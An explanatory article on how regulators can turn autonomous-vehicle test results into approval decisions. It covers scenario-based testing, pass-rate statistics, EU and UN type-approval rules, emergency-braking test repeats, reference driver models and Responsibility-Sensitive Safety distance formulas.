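# Testing autonomous vehicles against a required pass rate: how many tests are enough, and what they leave uncovered

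## What a required pass rate claims about a driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Standards bodies and legislatures define it in nearly the same words. BSI's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adapts its definition from SAE International, the engineering association that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and uses the term only for level 3 and above. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* defines the driving task as everything needed in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, excluding trip scheduling and the choice of destination.

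A regulator deciding whether to approve an autonomous vehicle needs evidence of how it drives, which tests can provide. The simplest way to turn test results into a decision is to set a required pass rate, the share of tests that the system must pass. For example, a regulator might approve a vehicle if it behaves compliantly in at least 99% of 1,000 tests, which allows at most ten failures.

The rule is invented. The United Nations rules drafted for automated driving in 2026 rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results are still a natural part of that evidence, and anyone who reads a count of passes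 has the same problem interpreting it.

Suppose a vehicle passes 992 of 1,000 tests. That score describes only the tests already run, but the regulator wants to know about future trips. The score is relevant to those trips only if the tests resembled the driving to come, there were enough of them to rule out luck, and the system on the road is still the one the testers examined.

### From the score to the road

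*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three terms for describing traffic situations at increasing levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a kind of situation in words, without numbers. An example is the cut-in, in which a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the vehicle under test. A logical scenario gives each quantity in the description a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every speed, distance and condition, so that a tester can run it.

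*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) describes a cut-in with only two quantities: the gap between the cars at the moment of the lane change, from 0 to 90 metres, and the rate at which that gap changes, from shrinking by 20 metres per second to growing by 10. A gap of 25 metres that shrinks by 5 metres per second is one concrete scenario.

There are infinitely many more concrete scenarios, as Menzel and colleagues point out, because a tester can always pick a value between two others. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) divided a similar cut-in, described by two numbers, into a grid and still had 3,420 combinations, over three times as many as the example rule has tests. Two numbers also leave out much of how a car changes lanes. The 2018 terms are still in use, but *On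 Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that give whole trajectories from those that give only attribute values, because people had been using the same term for both.

The cut-ins that matter depend on where the vehicle will drive. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. A system designed for dry motorways encounters fast cut-ins but no roundabouts. Within the domain, some concrete scenarios occur every day and others once in several years. The operational distribution describes how often each one occurs in real driving.

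Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the failure probability per scenario as their central measure. This is the chance that the system fails in a concrete scenario drawn from the operational distribution. They leave open whether "failure" means a crash, a near miss or a moment when a human takes over. The assessor has to choose, because a rate of crashes and a rate of near misses are different claims. In a test rule, this choice is part of the pass criterion, which determines whether the system's behaviour in one test was compliant.

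For cut-ins alone, the most direct estimate Feng and colleagues describe comes from driving the vehicle on public roads and dividing the number of accidents it has in cut-ins by the number of cut-ins it meets. Ordinary traffic supplies the cut-ins in the right proportions, whereas test designers have to set the proportions themselves, and the pass rate depends on their choice. In *Few-Shot Testing*, the cut-ins in which the simulated vehicle crashed almost never occur in natural driving. So 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary traffic would give almost any competent system a score near 100%, while 1,000 tests spread evenly over the grid would include many violent cut-ins and could give a good system a failing score. Both pass rates would be correct, but only the one from ordinary traffic directly estimates the failure probability per scenario. The other has to be corrected for how rarely the hard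 cases occur.

Myers and Saigol (2020) faced this problem in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, when they designed a scheme for a British scenario database. Besides the test results, they ask for how often each functional scenario occurs in driving and how probable each concrete version of it is when it occurs.

Even tests in the right proportions can mislead if each one is crude. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares simulated traffic scenarios, including 3,620 cut-ins, with simplified versions described by a few numbers. When the simplified cut-ins included the acceleration of the car cutting in, the tests that failed matched those in the originals more closely. Treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly made the match worse. It generally gave the vehicle under test less time to react, which created dangerous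 moments that the originals did not contain, so a system can fail such a test but handle the real event well.

Even if the tests match the driving, chance can still produce the wrong result. A system with a true failure probability of 1.5%, which is 1.5 times what the rule seems to allow, would fail 15 of 1,000 random tests on average. But in about 12% of such test campaigns, it would fail ten or fewer and be approved. A better system, with a true failure probability of 0.7%, would miss approval about one time in ten.

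Statisticians handle this with a confidence level, which is how often a test procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated it many times. Ten failures in 1,000 random tests support the statement, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 1.7%. They do not support the statement that it is below 1%, even though the score is exactly 99%. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a confidence bound of this kind, where the 95% describes the procedure, from a probability about the thing being tested. This matters to a regulator, who cannot conclude from the tests alone that there is a 95% chance that this vehicle's failure probability is below 1.7%. That conclusion would require a prior view of how good such vehicles tend to be.

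A pass rate describes the system as it was on the day of the tests. The usual calculation assumes a constant probability of failure, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold, because manufacturers change their software after approval and because the surroundings change. New roads and roadworks alter which scenarios occur and how often. If a motorway loses a lane to two years of repairs, cut-ins become tighter and more frequent, and the earlier pass rate no longer reflects the traffic there.

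### Why a learned system is harder to judge

The conditions above apply to every automated driving system. They are harder to meet and to check for a learned driving system, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote.

An assessor can examine hand-written rules as well as test results. If a line of code makes the vehicle brake whenever the gap falls below a certain number of seconds, an engineer can compare that line with the design document and reason about every gap, including untested ones. A trained network has no such line to check, because its response to a cut-in depends on millions of interacting parameters. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that engineers can prove properties of a traditional system from a model of its states, whereas tests of a neural network can reveal defects but never prove that there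 are none.

There is also no complete written specification to check the behaviour against. Menzel and colleagues say in a footnote that they think nobody can produce a complete set of requirements for the higher levels of automation. Myers and Saigol discuss a proposal from the developer FiveAI for a "Digital Highway Code", a detailed and measurable specification of good driving. In 2020 they judged that it would need substantial development before anyone could rely on it, and wrote separate criteria for each scenario instead. Hand-written systems also lack a complete specification, but their engineers at least wrote down what they intended. In a learned system, training examples replace much of the specification, and what they imply for a specific case, such as a cut-in at 18 metres in drizzle, is not written down anywhere.

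An assessor can also infer less from a driving system's pass in one test about how it will do in others. With most machinery, passing a hard test implies passing easier ones, just as a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether this holds for autopilots. They put eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end learned, through merges, lane changes and two types of intersection, varying the distances to other vehicles so that they could rank the tests by difficulty. All four learned autopilots had safety failures in tests that were easier than ones they had passed. Each had such failures in one or two of the four types of situation, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases for those types. Apollo was the only modular autopilot to fail this way, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

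One of their trials resembles the cut-in, except that the tested vehicle is the one merging. The vehicle, driven by the learned autopilot LMDrive, was waiting to merge as a car approached, 35 metres from the merge point, and it merged ahead of that car. The researchers then added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres. This should have made no difference, but the vehicle now waited until both cars had passed. Nothing dangerous happened. Li and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which autopilots passed a test and then failed it after the testers rotated the whole layout on the map without changing any distance or speed.

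These are open autopilots, and the percentages don't indicate how commercial fleets would perform. The modular designs didn't do well overall either, since all eight autopilots misjudged borderline cases in which the vehicle has to decide whether it can still go first. But the experiment undermines the assumption, which many test programmes depend on, that a system that copes with a hard cut-in will also cope with similar, milder ones. Testers have to check that assumption before relying on it for a learned system.

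The driving test for humans relies heavily on such assumptions. A short drive is enough because the examiner can assume a good deal about the candidate. Sifakis lists a mental model of the world, an understanding of the traffic rules and an awareness of what other drivers intend, and argues that an AI system that passes the same test has none of them. Even if one doubts that claim, a regulator should not assume that a machine has them.

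### Two questions inside one number

A pass rate blurs the difference between how often the system fails in situations like those tested and whether the tests included the situations and behaviours that matter. Running more random tests gives a more precise estimate of how often the system fails. Whether the tests included what matters is a question of coverage, which is the share of a defined set of situations or behaviours that the tests have exercised.

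Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 tests are cut-ins in heavy rain, and that the vehicle fails 10 of these and passes everything else. It scores 99% and gains approval, despite failing half of the cut-ins in heavy rain. If the testers replaced those 20 with cut-ins on a dry road, which the vehicle handles, the score would rise to 100% with no change to the vehicle.

Random sampling is slow to find rare kinds of failure. If one cut-in in 10,000 is of a kind that the system cannot handle, 1,000 random cut-ins will include none of that kind about nine times out of ten. The test result is still statistically sound, because the failure probability really is small. But a fleet that meets a million cut-ins a day would encounter that kind about 100 times a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences.

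A tester could run one test in each of the 3,420 cells of the cut-in grid, see the system pass them all and report full coverage. Zhao and colleagues point out that the residual risk, the risk of harm that remains after testing and repair, would still be unknown, because coverage measures which conditions have been tested and doesn't estimate how often failures will occur. The boundaries between cells are also partly arbitrary, and a single pass leaves the other conditions in its cell untested.

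Behaviours are harder to list than situations. When another car cuts in, a system might brake, ease off, change lanes or hold its speed, and which it does may depend on a detail that nobody thought to vary. A system's alternative behaviours are the different actions it could take in the situations it may meet, including those that no test has revealed. A table of gaps and speeds does not list them. In the LMDrive trial, a tester who had varied only the first car's position could have seen the vehicle merge promptly and never learned that a second car makes it wait.

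Zhao and colleagues use a simple model of a driving system with a single fault, which engineers repair as soon as a test exposes it. They compare tests drawn at random from the operational distribution with the same number spread evenly over the kinds of scenario. The even spread leaves the system safer on average if the fault belongs to a kind of scenario that is rare on the road, while random sampling does better if that kind is common. Nobody knows beforehand where the fault is, so a regulator who has settled on a required pass rate of 99% and on 1,000 tests still has to decide how to choose the tests.

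## What approval rules now ask for

The United Nations rules adopted in 2026 and the European Union's approval regulation both require the manufacturer to argue that its system is safe and to support the argument with evidence, including test results. Neither requires the system to pass a set share of a fixed number of tests. The closest thing to a required pass rate is in a narrower rule on automatic emergency braking.

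### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Several dozen governments coordinate their vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which meets under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, which an authority grants to a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

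An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules don't specify a crash rate or reaction time for this driver. A proposed clarification in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave manufacturers to explain how they define the driver and apply the comparison, and would not presume any single approach to be better. One manufacturer could model how quickly an attentive person brakes when a car cuts in, while another could compare crash rates over whole trips. The two methods might lead to different conclusions about whether the same system meets the standard.

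To gain approval, a manufacturer must first show that it has a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and dealing with hazards from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check these procedures. The manufacturer also tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, and assembles the results into a safety case. The safety case might claim, for example, that when another vehicle cuts in, the system avoids every collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid. That claim would need a description of how such a driver reacts and test results to compare with it. The authority examines all this and can ask for demonstrations or further tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences.

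Japan's representative, a co-chair of the working group that prepared both texts, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these duties "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session record in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

Some criteria remain, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which a single test can show a vehicle has broken. But the draft global regulation set no objective, quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. If a vehicle passed 992 of 1,000 tests, that score alone would not decide whether it was approved under these rules. The manufacturer would have to explain the eight failures, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept the explanation.

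Regulation No. 185, which was put to a vote in June, will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object. The six-month period for objections began when the Secretary-General notified those countries on 30 July 2026, according to the depositary notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month. Once in force, the regulation will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply it from that date. With the global regulation, each country instead decides through its own procedures whether to bring any of it into national law.

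The official guidance on applying the two texts is also unfinished. In September 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles sent a draft to the November session for consideration, and it could be adopted in March 2027 (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). The November version covers approval procedures, test environments and the structure of a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' document list (2026).

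That list also includes an October 2026 paper from Japan proposing that the working group examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Japan raised concerns that such a model's decisions are opaque, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to trace. It suggested identifying the issues first, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. For now, a learned driving system faces the same general requirements as any other, and its manufacturer must address in the safety case the difficulty of inferring its behaviour from a few tests.

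### The European Union's pass line for a cut-in

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding and applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area, run between fixed hubs or park themselves. It lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and toll stations. The manufacturer must use those relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain and create more for other critical situations it can reasonably foresee.

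For cut-ins, the regulation draws an exact line between collisions that the system must avoid and those that it may be unable to avoid. The line depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane,

time to collision > v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and β is the strongest braking the vehicle can use, which is set at 6 metres per second squared in the regulation. The delay before braking starts, ρ, is 0.1 seconds, and the time the brakes take to reach full force, τ, is 0.3 seconds. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, whom hard braking could throw to the floor, β falls to 2.4 and τ to 0.12.

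Take a gap that is closing at 5 metres per second. The first term is 5/12, or 0.42 seconds, and the delays add 0.25, so the line is at 0.67 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 3.3 metres. A gap of 25 metres closing at that speed leaves five seconds, and the system has no excuse for a collision. With standing passengers, the line moves out to 1.2 seconds, or 6 metres. At higher closing speeds the difference is much larger:

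| Closing speed | Line for belted passengers | Line for standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The rules set similar thresholds for other situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in clear view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the system must slow the vehicle by at least 20 km/h before impact.

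These lines are deterministic, so each concrete scenario falls on one side or the other. Where the system must avoid the collision, no failures are allowed, which amounts to a required pass rate of 100%. The regulation does not specify N, the number of tests. A vehicle that avoided a collision in three such cut-ins and one that did so in 3,000 would both have met the requirement in every test, although the second result is far stronger evidence. The lines are also not entirely fixed, since a manufacturer may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own measures and assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

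Part 3 of the regulation's third annex sets out the tests. Cut-in tests must cover different gaps and closing speeds, including cases where a collision can be avoided and cases where it can't. The vehicle cutting in must drive at constant speed in some tests and brake or accelerate in others, and testers must use a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle where suitable dummies exist. Other tests cover roundabouts, roadworks, a swerving pedestrian and a small branch in the lane, for which the vehicle should not brake hard. The lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes. Part 3 requires "sufficient test coverage" but doesn't specify how many times to run any test or what share the system must pass.

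The Commission's research centre confirmed this reading in official but non-binding guidance. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) write that the regulation lets the approval authority decide which verification tests to run and how many. They expect the manufacturer to carry out most of the tests in Part 3, while the authority agrees the test parameters and chooses which tests to conduct or witness. This seems looser than the regulation, under which the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests". Where the two conflict, the regulation prevails, as the guidance acknowledges.

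Besides these tests, the manufacturer has to meet two validation targets in its safety argument. The first is that the system as a whole must not increase the risk to passengers and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles. The second applies the same comparison to each safety-relevant scenario. A system like the one that scored 99% despite failing half of its cut-ins in heavy rain could fail the second target, provided that someone had listed such cut-ins as a scenario.

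The regulation gives one figure for acceptable risk, in a footnote that suggests an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result involves no unreasonable risk. The footnote doesn't convert the figure into a number of tests, and a track campaign of a few hundred runs would be far too small to confirm it.

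### Self-parking cars

Until 2026, the EU allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year of any one type of fully automated vehicle. In March 2026, the European Commission added requirements for cars that park themselves, to prepare for larger numbers of them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* replaces the cut-in formula with a simpler rule for these systems, whose top speed is 30 km/h. The systems must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path.

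One of the tests uses an object the size of the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or on the flat just beyond a ramp, and check that the vehicle stops and then continues once they remove it. The manufacturer specifies the object's size, and the regulation does not set how many times each test must be repeated.

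The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, based on the existing requirements and scenarios. It could in principle require ten successful stops at each position, or 99% success in a longer series, but it doesn't have to. Another country's authority could accept one stop at each position for the same car.

### The United States, Britain and China

US federal regulators do not approve vehicles before sale, so they have no approval to which they could attach a pass rate. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley notes that there is still no federal regulation for automated driving systems. The safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, to help form the government's position. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also began collecting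 comments in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and validation methods. That comment period runs until July 2027.

Some states add their own controls. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Manufacturers apply with evidence and certifications about their own testing, and the department does not run a scored series of tests on the vehicle.

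Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN rules use nearly the same comparison, and neither they nor the Act specify how many tests a vehicle must take or pass.

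China is preparing a mandatory national standard. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative said the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If those provisions include set test procedures, China's rules may be closer to a fixed test than the UN rules are.

### A rule that does count passes

The rules for one driver-assistance system do include repeat test runs and a limit on failures. UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking, in which the car warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists an amendment on the number of test runs and the analysis of failures, in force since January 2021.

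Under the amended regulation, testers run each set-up (one arrangement at one speed and one vehicle load) twice. If one run fails, they may repeat it once, and the set-up passes if two runs succeed. Each category of test also has a failure limit. In the car-to-car and car-to-pedestrian categories, no more than 10% of runs may fail, so a category with 40 runs allows four failures. The testers and the manufacturer must look for the cause of each failure.

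Two successes out of three are weak evidence about how a car performs in any one set-up. If a car fails 20% of its runs in a set-up, and the runs are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing both of the first two. If it fails one of them, it gets a repeat, which raises its total chance of passing the set-up to about 90%. The rule's 10% limit is stricter, because a car that failed 20% of its runs throughout the category would usually exceed it.

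ARAI's *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian standard for emergency braking (unrelated to UN Regulation No. 185), is based on this regulation. The Australian Government (2021) accepts the regulation's car-to-car requirements as equivalent to its own.

The regulation shows that authorities can write a pass rate into law and apply it. But the 10% does not measure how often emergency braking fails in traffic, because the tests use a short list of set-ups on a track rather than a random sample of driving. The figure also would not suit an automated driving system, because a driverless vehicle has no driver who should be watching the road and can brake when the system fails.

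### Fixed thresholds or safety cases

One advantage of a fixed threshold is that everyone knows the rule in advance. A manufacturer can tell whether its system is ready, and two manufacturers with the same results get the same decision. Outsiders can also check that decision. If a vehicle needed 990 passes in 1,000 tests and had 985, a court or a rival company could see that the authority should have refused approval. Checking a safety case of several hundred pages is much harder, especially when part of the evidence is confidential. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis and opens it to the authority for inspection.

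Safety cases make it hard to treat manufacturers equally. The manufacturer chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and the authority has to notice what is missing. If each authority also decides how many tests to witness, a manufacturer may get an easier examination in one country than in another. Ciuffo and colleagues wrote their guidance partly to make practice more uniform across the EU, but it does not set the number of tests.

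Supporters of safety cases can answer that a single test list would suit few systems. A shuttle on a fixed two-kilometre route and a lorry on a motorway meet different hazards, so 1,000 tests chosen for one would mostly be wasted on the other. A safety case can start from the hazards in each operational design domain. It is also accompanied by duties that continue after approval, such as monitoring and managing software changes.

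They can also warn that manufacturers may design for the test. Once a regulator publishes its scenarios, a developer can tune the system to them. For a learned driving system, the developer might only need to add many close copies of the scenarios to the training data. The pass rate would rise, but the system might be no better in other situations. Li and colleagues found that learned autopilots failed tests easier than ones they had passed, so success in the published tests may not extend even to milder versions of them.

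This is an argument against publishing the exact tests, though, which a fixed threshold doesn't require. A regulator can announce the pass criterion, the number of tests and the failures allowed, then draw the concrete scenarios at random and keep them secret until the day of the test. The EU regulation already does part of this by having the authority define the combinations of test parameters. Safety cases are open to similar abuse, since a manufacturer can look for the comparison method that makes its system look good, and the proposed UN guidance would not presume any method to be better than another.

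A safety case needs thresholds too, so the two approaches differ less than the dispute suggests. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, so someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable and how much testing is enough to support the claim. The disagreement is largely about whether the manufacturer or the regulator makes these decisions, and whether the public can see them.

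A regulator could set a minimum and still require a safety case. For cut-ins, it could use the EU's line as the pass criterion, sample several hundred cut-ins from the side of that line where the system must avoid a collision, and refuse approval if the system failed more than a stated number. A system that met this minimum would still need a convincing safety case for the rest of its driving. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, and the working group is already planning a second phase. The group's agenda includes testing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a European Commission paper from October 2026 lists generating evidence among the items that need more work.

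## Deciding what counts as a pass in one test

Calculating a pass rate requires deciding whether the vehicle behaved acceptably in each test. Sometimes this is obvious, as when the vehicle hits a stationary car in clear view. But many ordinary situations have several good solutions, and a criterion that allows only one of them will fail vehicles that drive well.

### A cyclist ahead

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed 18 experts a video of one such situation. An automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into it. The passenger is on the way to an important meeting. The interviewers asked what would happen next, but some experts also volunteered what the vehicle should do. Only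 one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because a car that follows for a long time makes the cyclist uncomfortable and holds up traffic. Another expected it to overtake, saying that UK law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

A criterion for this test should accept at least three courses of action: waiting behind the cyclist, overtaking with a wide gap where the law allows it, or slowing down and overtaking later. It should fail a vehicle that squeezes past within the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3-metre lane leaves only 1.2 metres for the cyclist and the gap between them, so passing inside the line is more dangerous than crossing it.

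Crossing the line is also wrong if another car is coming. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) converts the British Highway Code's instruction to check that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" into a distance that a computer can test. In a simplified version, a car at 50 km/h passes a cyclist at 13 km/h, pulling out 10 metres behind and returning 10 metres ahead. Including the lengths of the car and the bicycle, the car has to gain about 26 metres on the bicycle, which takes 2.5 seconds. It travels 35 metres in that time, as does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the oncoming car must be at least 70 metres away at the start, plus a safety margin.

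A criterion can also pass an unsafe system, which Li and colleagues call false acceptance. They give the example of a vehicle that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. A reckless system would pass this test too. The cyclist test has the same weakness on an empty road, because a system that never checks for oncoming traffic would still overtake safely. Adding an oncoming car 50 metres away would expose this fault. The opposite error, false rejection, occurs when testers create a situation that no vehicle could handle, such as a cyclist swerving into the vehicle's path two metres ahead, and blame the system for the collision.

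### Rules for one test and rules for many

Myers and Saigol list five criteria for good driving and use two kinds of rule to check them. The system must never break a prescriptive rule. A risk-based rule gives each run a severity level, and the assessor looks at how often each level occurs over many tests.

| Criterion | Kind of rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive: no collisions when all other road users behave reasonably | A system can reasonably avoid all of these |
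| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based: scored by the severity of the collision | Some of these collisions are unavoidable, but the system's decisions affect the risk |
| Obey traffic rules | Prescriptive when others behave reasonably, otherwise risk-based | Drivers may have to break a rule to avoid a crash that someone else is causing |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based: always less severe than a collision | A briefly reduced gap may be better than harsh braking |
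| Be considerate to other road users | Risk-based | Confusing or obstructive driving is undesirable, but may occasionally bring benefits such as smoother traffic |

For the severity levels, they suggest a scale like the one in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults. That scale has four levels, from cosmetic damage to life-threatening or fatal injuries.

A run that breaks no prescriptive rule can still go badly. A vehicle that passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare has caused no collision but has left far too small a margin. If this happens once in 1,000 runs, it might be the least bad response to a car drifting across the line, but one run in ten would indicate a dangerous pattern. A single run cannot show which is the case, so the assessor has to compare how often such events occur at each severity level with the limit the regulator sets for that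 level.

This scheme is hard to combine with a required pass rate of 99%. Breaking a prescriptive rule in one test fails the whole system, so no such failures are allowed. The risk-based rules produce severity levels, so the regulator would have to choose a cut-off between pass and fail. If every run with an injury counted as one failure, ten runs with a sprained wrist in 1,000 tests would give the same 99% score as ten runs with a death. The regulator could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each severity level.

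The cyclist case shows a weakness in the scheme. A cyclist who rides slowly is behaving reasonably, so the rule on traffic law is prescriptive, and a vehicle that crossed the solid line would fail the entire approval in one test. Yet several of the experts recommended crossing the line. A regulator who agrees with them would have to write an exception, preferably into traffic law itself, so that it also applies to human drivers. Myers and Saigol expected that some laws might change for automated vehicles, but they did not settle when it is safe to overtake a cyclist.

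Their scoring rules are short computer programs that read a log of each run. If the regulator changes a rule, assessors can rescore the old logs without repeating the tests, as long as the logs contain the necessary data. They can also score the logs with several versions of a disputed rule to see how much the pass rate changes.

### Matching a reference driver

A regulator could simulate a competent driver in each test scenario and require the system to do at least as well, instead of writing rules for each scenario. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes such driver models. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* describes a driver model, based on the regulation, that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold. A second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can begin by braking gently. According to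 *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), its maximum braking is also 6 metres per second squared, but its reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

Such a difference in reaction time can decide whether a system fails. Suppose another car cuts in and the vehicle is closing on it at 10 metres per second. A driver who reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes fully needs about 12 metres to match its speed, while one who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs about 16. If the gap is 14 metres, only the faster driver avoids a collision. A system that collides in this test would therefore fail if the faster driver is the standard, but might pass if the slower one is.

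A weak reference passes systems that crash where a good driver would not. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman concluded in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the driver models in Regulation No. 157 need substantial improvement for regulatory use, partly because they do not adequately reflect how urgent a situation is. A reference that is too careful would fail systems that drive as safely as most people would want. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that such a reference could also make automated vehicles less useful.

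Myers and Saigol had two objections to this method. First, the regulator would have to develop and verify its own driving algorithm. Second, if every system had to match the reference in every scenario, developers might have to copy how the reference makes decisions, so all systems would drive alike. A system that did slightly worse than the reference in one kind of cut-in would fail even if it did much better in ten others.

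The second objection is weaker if the regulator compares only outcomes, or compares them over a whole set of scenarios. For example, the EU's collision-avoidance condition for cut-ins is a formula derived from braking, but it lets the vehicle avoid the collision by steering. The first objection remains, and it gets harder to answer as the situations become more varied, because a model of when to brake for a cut-in doesn't cover whether to overtake a cyclist.

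The EU-funded project BERTHA has developed models of the different ways people drive, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). These models could make simulated traffic more realistic, but a regulator would still have to choose which kind of driver to use as the standard for a pass.

### A formal set of rules

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote it while working at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They argued that no vehicle can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore requires a vehicle never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. If everyone followed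 the rules, there would be no accidents.

The best-known rule sets a minimum following distance, d:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the one in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The vehicle behind accelerates at a for the ρ seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at b or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

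If two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A driver who kept the two-second gap recommended in the Netherlands would be 40 metres behind and would fail. If b were 6 instead of 4, the minimum would fall to 36.3 metres and the same driver would pass.

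The choice of values is therefore a policy decision, and the proposal left it to discussion with regulators. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says the values set the balance between safety and usefulness, which can differ between places. With cautious values, RSS counts normal driving as a fail. A crude test can also fail a vehicle when another car has just cut in and shortened the gap, although RSS requires only a proper response, such as braking until the distance is safe again.

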